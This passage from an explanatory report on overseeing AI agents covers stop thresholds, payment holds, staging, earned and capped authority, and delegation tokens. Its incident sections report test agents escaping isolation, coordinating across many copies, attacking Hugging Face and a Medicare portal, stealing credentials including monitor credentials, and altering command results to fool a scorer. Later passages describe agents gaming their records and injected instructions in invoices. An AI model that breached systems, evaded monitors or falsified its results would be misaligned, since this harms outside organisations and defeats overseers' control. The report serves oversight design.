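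The accident would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source, either the controller or TCAS. The rules and manuals of the time were unclear about which to obey. The International Civil Aviation Organization then tightened the rules so that a crew must follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite. Once the crew reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

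This precedence makes sense because TCAS has fresher data than a controller and can coordinate both aircraft faster. It isn't absolute, though, because TCAS doesn't detect terrain, for example, so a warning of approaching ground takes priority over it.

An organisation with several monitors over an agent also has to decide which instructions take precedence when they conflict. For the invoice agent, a simple rule that any stop overrides any permission would be enough. If the rate counter suspends payments while a clerk with an outdated screen approves the next batch, the batch stays on hold. A rule is harder to write for an agent that controls part of a power grid, because stopping halfway through a switching operation may be more dangerous than finishing it.

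### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI reconstructed what its staff knew and when.

- 27 June: a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
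- 5 July: after the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal software service, another alert led responders to signs that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11 July: agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems.
- 13 July: the last attacks on Hugging Face took place.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
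- 19 July: a tool reported unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems.
- 20 July: responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face began. In June, staff received the alert but wrongly let the run continue. In July, the stop covered only the damaged service, and the tests soon resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how much the agents were communicating with one another.

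METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated that communication with the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. A monitor that checked each agent separately could miss such a pattern, just as a payment limit on each copy does not cap total spending.

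OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with linking separate signals into evidence of an intrusion. But the alert did not reach on-call staff promptly. Anzenna, a security vendor, explains in its commentary *The agent was cheating on a test* that the system never raised the alert's priority or called anyone. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

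Stopping the agents took time even after OpenAI started to investigate. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, and responders removed the agents' accounts and footholds in the first hours of 20 July. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. An organisation can't quickly stop every copy of an agent without a complete list of the copies.

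Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes that the stolen secrets included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's monitoring tool. Anyone who holds such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, so the credentials should be stored where the monitored agents can't reach them.

The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered the apparent result of some commands in roughly 7% of them. The changes it saw were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two are describing different logs. For the invoice agent, the sensible precaution is to compare its log with the bank's statement every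 day.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this claim after improving the monitor with knowledge of the incident, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards or the planned fixes.

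A person can reasonably decide whether to stop a slow intrusion, but a program has to make the first decision about fast payments. An hour is short compared with an attack that lasts days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, an average of about 320 an hour. The invoice agent's fault would cost $36 million in an hour.

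### Files from the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

No alarm sounded at the time, and OpenAI found the breach only in a review of old agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The evidence had been in OpenAI's records since June, but nobody had looked for it. A complete log speeds up detection only if a person or an automated system reads it promptly.

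OpenAI then waited until 10 September (Australian time) to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff saw the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They had initially rated the incident as low impact.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
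|---|---|---|
| From first non-public data taken until OpenAI linked it to its agents | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks |
| From that discovery until OpenAI told the affected organisation | Same day | At least 4 weeks |
| From first non-public data taken until the affected organisation cut access | About 2 days | About 88 days |

The comparison is a little unfair to Services Australia, because the intrusion into its portal was much smaller and left less to notice. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. An agent's operator may therefore be the only one able to detect some of the harm the agent does to others.

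Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised the company would in future notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but it is one case, described by the company responsible.

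Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and that by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents.

### When a stop comes too late

The main objection to monitoring is that some actions can't be undone. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse a payment or make a stolen file private again. An organisation can partly address this by delaying an action's final effect until the monitor has had time to check it.

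Suppose the bank holds each of the invoice agent's payments for H seconds before sending it. The loss becomes

action rate × (detection delay + stopping time − H) × harm per action

or nothing if H is longer than the other two times together. If detection and stopping take 60 seconds, a 15-minute hold eliminates the $600,000 loss, provided the stop also cancels the payments in the queue. Suppliers wait an extra 15 minutes, which few of them would notice.

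The hold does little about the agent's ordinary error of one wrong payment a day. If finance finds such errors only at its month-end check, the company would have to hold every payment for up to a month to catch them. Delays work best against faults that a monitor can detect quickly. If a payment already looks suspicious, a longer delay may be worth the inconvenience. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

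Share trading also has a gap between agreement and payment, which in the US has been one business day since May 2024. But a trade is binding once it executes, so the gap doesn't by itself give anyone a right to cancel. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier prices, and people whose trades were just short of that threshold kept their losses. After Knight Capital's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. A company shouldn't count on a reversal when somebody else decides whether to grant it.

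Staging limits how much an action can affect before anyone has seen its results. An engineer who wants an agent to change 1,000 servers can have it change ten first, check them for signs of trouble, and let it continue only if there are none. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without staging it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. If the update had first gone to 1% of those machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed.

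Each stage has to last longer than it takes to detect a problem. If each stage lasts an hour, a change that causes trouble only at the end of the month will pass through all of them.

Rollback restores an earlier state from a saved copy. It works well for source code and reasonably well for a database that nothing outside depends on. Suppose finance discovers a fault in the invoice agent and restores the company's ledger to its state from an hour earlier. This removes the bad entries but also the records of about 250 good payments that the bank has already made. If the agent restarts from the restored ledger, it may pay all 250 again. Finance has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

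When the organisation can't restore the earlier state, it can sometimes compensate, for example by asking a supplier to return an overpayment, though this depends on the supplier's cooperation. Neither method can make a leaked secret private again, but replacing a stolen password makes it useless. Actions that nobody can delay, stage or reverse need a check before they happen, and monitoring can only limit how often they recur.

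### Alert overload

People will eventually ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. Suppose a program examines 2,000 payments a day, one of which is wrong. It catches 90% of wrong payments and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. On average, it raises about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. A clerk who learns this from experience will start to dismiss the alarms.

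Alarms also tend to arrive together, because one fault can trigger many of them. Before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to respond sensibly. Grouping related alarms and showing the most serious first helps if the grouping is right. At Hugging Face, the monitor connected the signals but gave the result too low a priority.

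The volume of records is also a problem for investigators. Hugging Face used AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an analyst's request from an attacker's, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Any organisation that plans to rely on AI for this work should test the model on attack records beforehand.

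### Stops for nothing

A more sensitive monitor catches faults sooner but also interrupts more good work. The invoice agent averages 4.17 payments a minute. If the payments arrive independently at random, a Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of them in a minute. The table compares three thresholds for an automatic stop.

| Payments in a minute that trigger a stop | False stops | Loss before the runaway fault triggers it |
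|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 a day | $10,000 |
| 15 | 1 in about 3 months | $15,000 |
| 20 | 1 in about 400 years | $20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 costs an extra $10,000 per fault and almost eliminates false stops. The 400-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because real invoices arrive in bunches. The company should therefore set the threshold from its own records, including those from month-ends. The calculation still shows that a monitor for a very fast fault doesn't need to be especially sensitive.

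For less obvious signs, the company has to decide whether to stop first and investigate afterwards. The rule for refusing a suspicious card payment works here too, with p as the chance that the alarm is real and C as the cost of an unnecessary stop. The difference is that the loss grows by ℓ every second during the time w that a person needs to decide, so stopping first is cheaper when

p × ℓ × w > (1 − p) × C

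Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real, but a real one means a loss of $10,000 a second until the agent is stopped, and a clerk needs five minutes to check each alarm. Letting the agent run during the check then costs an average of $150,000 per alarm. Stopping it first is worthwhile unless a false stop costs more than about $158,000, and delaying some 20 invoices by five minutes costs almost nothing.

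By the same comparison, a pause was the better choice at OpenAI on 27 June. Interrupting a test wastes some computing time and delays a result, so even a modest chance of serious trouble would have justified it. C is much higher for a hospital or a power grid, because people still need the service while it is off. When an alarm is doubtful in these settings, it may be better to restrict the agent, for example to read-only access, while a person takes over the controls.

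Outsiders can also exploit automatic stops. Someone who learns that 20 payments in a minute suspend the invoice agent could send a flood of small, valid-looking invoices to keep it suspended. The company can make this harder by having the gateway limit each supplier separately before the company-wide counter applies. It also needs people with enough practice to pay urgent invoices by hand while the agent is off.

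## Widening and narrowing authority on evidence

When a monitor suspends the invoice agent, finance has to decide how much freedom the agent gets after the restart. A clerk could review every payment at first, and finance could relax the review as clean payments accumulate. It could bring in a new agent the same way. Finance needs to know how long a clean record must be, what it allows the agent to do, and what should end that permission. Aviation and card payments both have rules that set numerical criteria for such decisions.

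### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Since the 1950s, US rules have kept two-engine airliners within an hour's flight of a suitable airport unless the FAA specifically authorises more. The FAA calls operations beyond that limit ETOPS. According to a 2003 FAA notice, an airline had to show that its engines and aircraft were reliable enough to get this authorisation. To fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, it normally needed an aircraft type whose engines had run reliably for at least 250,000 hours across the world fleet.

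As engines improved, the FAA let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport. Flights up to 180 minutes away became routine, and the Boeing 777 received selective approval for 207 minutes, according to Defense Daily. The FAA codified and expanded the scheme in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* averages this rate over the past 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. The last column of the table shows the shutdown rate multiplied by the diversion time.

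| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance that the other engine also fails during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 16,700 |
| More than 180 minutes, for example 300 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |

The FAA requires lower engine failure rates for longer diversions because the remaining engine has more time to fail. It accepts 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for a 120-minute approval only if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would reduce the rate to 0.02. Both figures appear in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, which was checked for updates in September 2026. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01, eight-hour flights on two engines would have a shutdown about once in 6,200 flights.

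A fleet that exceeds its permitted shutdown rate does not automatically lose its approval. The companies that hold the type certificates for the aircraft and engine must tell airlines what to change to bring the world average down. Each airline also tracks the shutdown rate of its own engines. If that rate passes 0.05 for flights of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 or 0.02 beyond that, the airline must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. It must also report each unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, whatever the average.

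The FAA can also shorten the permitted diversion. In April 2018 it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from as much as 330 minutes to 140, after cracked compressor blades had shut down some of these engines. When one engine stops, the other has to work harder for the rest of the flight, and on these aircraft the extra strain could crack its blades too. The multiplication in the table assumes that the engines fail independently, which was not a safe assumption here.

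### Card payments without a second proof of identity

Online card payments in the EU normally require strong customer authentication, which means customers must prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code on their phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets a payment provider skip this check for payments that its software rates as low-risk. The largest payment the provider can exempt depends on its fraud rate.

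| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The pattern resembles ETOPS. For cards, multiplying each amount by its fraud rate gives 13, 15 and 5 cents, so a larger permission doesn't greatly increase the expected loss on any payment. Even with an exemption, the provider's software must check each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending, and a payment that shows them needs authentication however good the provider's record is.

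The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. One objection, raised in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), was that measuring payments of every size together would make the higher limits hard to reach.

The calculation also combines exempt payments with authenticated ones, which could hide a high fraud rate on the exempt payments. Suppose a provider handles €80 million of authenticated payments with 0.02% fraud and €20 million of exempt payments with 0.2% fraud. Its overall rate is 0.056%, low enough to exempt payments of up to €250, although the rate on exempt payments is more than three times the limit. A company that measures an agent's errors should calculate separate error rates for reviewed and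 unreviewed payments.

Article 20, *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, sets out how a provider loses the exemption. As soon as its fraud rate exceeds the limit, the provider must tell the regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It can start again after one quarter at or below the limit. A provider with 0.08% card fraud for two consecutive quarters would lose the €250 exemption but could keep the one for €100.

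The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Parliament and Council reached political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The Commission's 2023 proposal kept strong customer authentication but left the exemptions to new technical standards that the EBA would draft, so the amounts and fraud rates may change. The proposal would also require providers to monitor transactions, and would allow both proofs of identity to be of the same kind, such as two things the customer knows, if they are independent.

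### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the invoice company will end routine review once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 is wrong. As with tests before launch, if n payments contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The company therefore needs 30,000 payments without an error, which takes 15 days at 2,000 a day. If one payment turns out to be wrong, it needs about 47,000 payments in total, or 24 days.

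At its usual rate of one wrong payment a day, the agent has about a one in three million chance of completing 15 days without an error. But it could easily complete them without anyone noticing one. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, a record with no reported errors supports an upper bound of

3 / (c × n)

If only 13.6% of errors were caught, as in Anthropic's tester study, 30,000 payments with no reported error would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1 in 1,360. The trial would have to last 110 days to support the original claim.

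Restarting the trial after every error also weakens it. An agent that gets 1 payment in 10,000 wrong has a 5% chance of passing a single trial of 30,000 payments. It makes about 50 errors in a working year, and if each one starts a new trial, its chance of passing at least once that year is about 90%. An agent with twice the error rate would have about a 20% chance. To avoid this, the company can limit the number of attempts or judge the agent on its whole record, including failures.

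After the company ends review, it also learns much less about the agent's errors, because an overpaid supplier may say nothing. Airlines don't have this problem with engine shutdowns, which crews notice. A clerk could check 100 random payments a day in about 50 minutes, but at that rate would take 300 working days to check 30,000. So the company may have to accept a weaker claim about the agent's current error rate than the one it used to end review.

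### When a good record misleads

An error rate doesn't measure the size of the errors. If 1 payment in 10,000 is wrong and each error costs $1,000, the expected loss is 10 cents a payment. A clerk's 30-second review costs 25 cents, so the company can reasonably stop reviewing. But the runaway fault could cost $3 million in five minutes. The expected loss from that fault would be below 25 cents a payment only if its chance of starting at any given payment were below 1 in 12 million. Showing that the chance is this low would take 36 million payments without the fault, or 72 years of work. The company should therefore keep its payment cap however good the agent's record is.

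An agent's record may also consist mostly of actions that could do little harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls it sampled were irreversible. At that share, a record of 30,000 calls would contain about 240 irreversible ones. If all 240 went well, the failure rate for irreversible calls could still be as high as 1 in 80.

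An agent's track record also becomes less relevant when its task changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that moves from editing and testing code to pushing it to a shared server. The model, its software and its tools may be unchanged, but its actions now affect other people. Its success at editing and testing is little evidence of how it will behave on the server.

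The statistics assume that future payments resemble past ones, and attackers can make them different. Some credit-card fraudsters repay on time for months until the bank raises their limit, then spend the full amount and disappear. A dishonest supplier could send small, correct invoices until the company stops reviewing payments to it. If the supplier finds an injected instruction that fools the agent once, the same text will probably work again, so an agent with a clean record could fail on every invoice that contains it.

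A new model voids the earlier approval, but the company may still be able to use some of what it learned from the old one. The FAA can reduce the number of service hours it requires if the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft, although experience with the new aircraft must still make up a significant portion of the total. A company could similarly shorten the trial for a new model from 15 days to ten if the tools and invoices stay the same. Without such a reduction, an agent whose model changes every six weeks would spend half its working days on trial.

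### How users of coding agents extend trust

Individual users also give agents more freedom with experience, usually without setting a threshold. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, mainly from late 2025 to early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

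Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The interruptions are only weak evidence of good oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped in time. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more intervention anyway.

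People who use a product for 750 sessions probably differ from those who try it a few times, so the figures don't show how one person's trust develops. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they had never wanted. Nearly all of the work was software development, where people can test the result before using it.

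Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Anthropic estimates that humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls made through its public API for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But a company that set human involvement according to risk would often want more of it for complex work.

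On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they offer no protection when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, advises governments not to require approval of every action and argues that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, though the poor record of approval prompts supports the advice.

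### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

If an agent can earn authority, it can also gain by making its record look better than it is. A coding agent may write the tests that it then passes, for example. Zhang and Zhang therefore separate the authority an agent currently has from a ceiling that the user fixes at the start. Let B be the set of effects under the ceiling and let P′ be the authority that the system proposes to give the agent. The agent's active authority is

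P = P′ ∩ B

so it includes only what lies within both sets. The system can narrow P at any time but can widen it only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. The invoice agent might start with a limit of $500 a payment under a ceiling of $5,000. A clean record could raise the limit to $2,000 and later to $5,000, but only a new decision by finance could raise it to $6,000.

If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to get all the authority the ceiling allows. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the ceiling as the only firm guarantee in such cases. A tighter guarantee needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluator's verdict or a person's fresh signature. For the invoice agent, the bank's statement and the suppliers' own accounts would be better evidence than the agent's log.

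The user also lists which changes to the agent leave the permission in force. Switching to another model provider might suspend it, even if the new model attempts only small payments. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling, provided that every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates the action's effects. The proof doesn't cover mistakes within the ceiling, such as paying the wrong supplier $900.

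### Refusing an order approved under older authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes how a system could adjust an agent's authority while the agent is running, using a trading agent as an example.

1. It collects evidence, such as test results, and checks that each item is still valid and applies to current conditions.
2. It decides which claims the evidence supports, for example that the agent can trade safely without supervision.
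3. It applies the company's policy to those claims and sets the agent's limits, always under a fixed ceiling.
4. Whenever these limits change in either direction, it adds one to a counter called the authority epoch. Each approved order carries the epoch number in force at the time.
5. Just before an order goes out, an enforcement point compares its number with the current one and refuses the order if they differ.

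Because of the check on current conditions, an agent can lose some of its authority even when it hasn't changed. Once prices start to swing wildly, for example, a test done in a calm market is still valid, but it no longer shows that the agent can handle the market.

The epoch number is for orders that are already waiting when an agent's authority changes. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. Software that checks only for an approval would still send the order, but an enforcement point that compares the epoch numbers refuses it. The order then needs a new approval under the lower limit.

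Shajari tested a prototype in one simulated trading domain. In one scenario, the market moved outside the tested conditions, and the system cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and restricted it to proposing orders instead of trading live. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its earlier authority back. The system correctly left the agent's authority unchanged when a dashboard's colour theme changed.

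Another scenario applied two policies to the same evidence after the same market change. The cautious policy set a $1,000 limit for the agent and barred it from live trading, while the more tolerant one set a $5,000 limit and let it continue live. Even with evidence of what an agent is likely to do, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The prototype also refused an order approved under epoch 1 after the epoch had changed to 2, so the order never reached the simulated broker. This test sent the old order directly to the enforcement point, without a queue. The same person designed the framework, the software and the scenarios, so the tests show that the mechanism works as intended in these cases, but not how often it would make the right decision in a real market.

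The mechanism can respond only to changes that the system detects. Shajari fed the changes directly into the tests, so the tests don't measure how long detection would take or how many changes the system would miss. An attacker who can fake bad news might also make the system repeatedly cut an honest agent's authority.

Checking a single epoch number won't detect every outdated approval. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has passed a compliance check. If compliance withdraws its consent while the order waits, the epoch doesn't change because the agent's general authority hasn't changed. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

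The tests also did not show an agent earning more authority than it started with. Shajari suggests a company could require a minimum period of observation, evidence from several sources, tests under stress and no critical violations before widening an agent's limits. The company would widen them separately for each kind of action, since success with ordinary shares is little evidence of success with derivatives. Simulated trading leaves out problems such as partly filled orders, so the first live limits should be small.

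Shajari also suggests that an agent may need to lose authority faster than it gains it. The EU card rules do roughly the opposite, since a provider loses an exemption after two bad quarters and regains it after one good quarter. That may be tolerable when exempt payments are at most €500 each and the provider still checks each payment for signs of fraud. For the invoice agent, it would be safer to lower the limit on the day a serious error is discovered and require a full new trial before raising it.

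Lowering the limit may not affect payments that have already reached the bank. Suppose finance cuts it from $5,000 to $1,000 while 200 payments above $1,000 wait in the bank's queue. The bank doesn't check the company's epoch number, so it will send them unless someone cancels them. The company can reduce this risk by holding payments at its own gateway and comparing epoch numbers just before it releases each one. A payment above the new limit could still go out if the limit changes between that comparison and the bank's transfer. The bank could prevent this only by checking the number as part of making the payment.

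## Who enforces the permission and who is liable

The invoice company can lower its agent's payment limit, but once a payment has reached the bank, only the bank can refuse it. A permission therefore depends partly on which organisation can enforce it. The regulator and air traffic control enforce permissions in aviation, the broker and the exchange in stock markets, and the system's owner in cyber-security. For AI agents, the check is often part of the product, so the company that sells the agent also runs the check on it.

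### What each controller can see and stop

| Controller | What it can see | What it can stop | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulator and air traffic control | Designs, reports of faults, and aircraft in controlled airspace | An aircraft type, an airline or one flight | In the US, the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety |
| Broker | The orders its customers send through it | Those orders, before they reach an exchange | It earns commission on trades |
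| Exchange | All orders on its own market | Trading in a share, or a member's access | It earns fees on trades and may lose business if it halts alone |
| Owner of the target system | Each request and the credential used | Any request to that system | It may want to keep out a rival's agent |
| Agent's vendor | Instructions, tool calls and often the model's reasoning, across many customers | Every copy that runs on its servers | Interruptions make its product less attractive |

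A broker earns commission on trades, but it also has reason to be careful about which ones it allows. It may have to cover trades that a customer can't pay for, and the Market Access Rule makes it responsible for its controls. An agent's vendor usually bears little of the direct loss when its permission check fails, though it can lose customers if the failure is public. The vendor may also be the main source of evidence about the check, as Anthropic is for Claude Code's auto mode.

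Regulators have conflicts of interest too. Until 1996, US law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Boeing employees still do part of the agency's certification work.

A system's owner can have good and bad reasons to refuse an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, and alleged that Comet disguised its agent's visits as a person's. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted shoppers to see its ads. Amazon has a real security interest in knowing whether a visitor is an agent, and a commercial interest in turning away a competitor's agent.

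When a vendor hosts the agent, no single organisation has all the records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the vendor holds the agent's step-by-step history while the customer holds the logs of the systems it used. It advises customers to look for unusual behaviour in their own logs, though Mitiga has a commercial interest in that advice.

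By the same account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests between July and October 2026. About half of the cases reached an outside party, which had never given the agents permission. Once an agent had escaped its developer's controls, only the outside party's own systems could still enforce limits on it.

### When an agent borrows a user's login

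Suppose a clerk gives the invoice agent her banking password. If the agent pays a fraudster, the bank's log lists the payment under the clerk's name, so nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent made it. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, describes sharing credentials with agents as a common way to give them access. This is a particular problem for payments and health records, where organisations need to prove who did what. Companies can give their own agents separate identities, but a shop or bank has little control over its customers' agents and may struggle to distinguish them from people.

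*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines OAuth token exchange, which supports two ways for one party to use another's rights. It extends OAuth 2.0, the common method by which a user lets a program into an account without handing over a password. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the two parties apart. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the system can identify both that party and the one it represents.

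With delegation, the token contains the names of both the party that delegated the authority and the agent using it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation for agents because it creates a record of both from the first step.

### One payment, from the clerk to the bank

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and one that records what the user has delegated. A payment could use these tokens together with token exchange.

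1. The clerk signs in with the company's identity provider, the service that confirms who people are. It issues an ID token for her.
2. The company has registered the agent with the same provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also describe its model and known limitations.
3. The clerk reads the payment details and signs a delegation token. It refers to the first two tokens and allows one payment of $1,000 for invoice 4471, to the supplier's registered account, within 15 minutes.
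4. The agent asks the company's authorisation server for a token that the bank will accept. It presents the clerk as the "subject", on whose behalf it acts, and itself as the "actor".
5. The server checks that the tokens are genuine and that this agent may act for this clerk. It then issues a short-lived token that names both of them, the bank and the permitted payment.
6. The bank compares the payment with the token, refuses it if they differ, and logs both names.

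An investigator could later recover four facts.

| Fact | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk | ID token |
| Agent | The invoice agent, copy 3 | Agent-ID token |
| Scope | $1,000 for invoice 4471, registered account, 15 minutes | Delegation token and the bank's token |
| Approval | The clerk, at 10:02 | Her signature, with a copy of what she saw |

Token exchange has no standard field for the last entry, so the company would have to save the approval screen itself, as recommended in the access-request design in Biometric Update. If a standing rule allowed the payment, the entry should name the rule and the person who wrote it.

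The agent's own token can also prevent misunderstandings. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text but logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal supplies a specialist's video, which the agent can't use, and the doctor overlooks a standard caveat in its recommendation. If the agent had used a token that recorded this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

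### Gaps in the chain

Token exchange doesn't tie the new token to the tokens exchanged for it, so the bank's token can remain valid after the clerk's delegation ends. Jones and colleagues' sample tokens include one that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour.

The two names also don't prove that the named agent sent the request. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief's payment would appear under the agent's name. NIST points to one remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it also holds a particular secret key. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another, a vault that stores the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it, which the company can cancel.

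Longer chains of agents are harder to handle. Suppose a purchasing agent passes an invoice to a checking agent, which passes it to the payment agent. The token can list all three, with the payment agent as the current actor and the others nested inside. But under the standard, the bank may consider only the user and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the payment. The earlier agents are listed for information, which can help an investigator, but the bank can't refuse the payment because of them.

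*AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every system along such a chain verify the authority back to the person who started the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actors across several kinds of token. It was an individual's first draft, set to expire on 1 November 2026.

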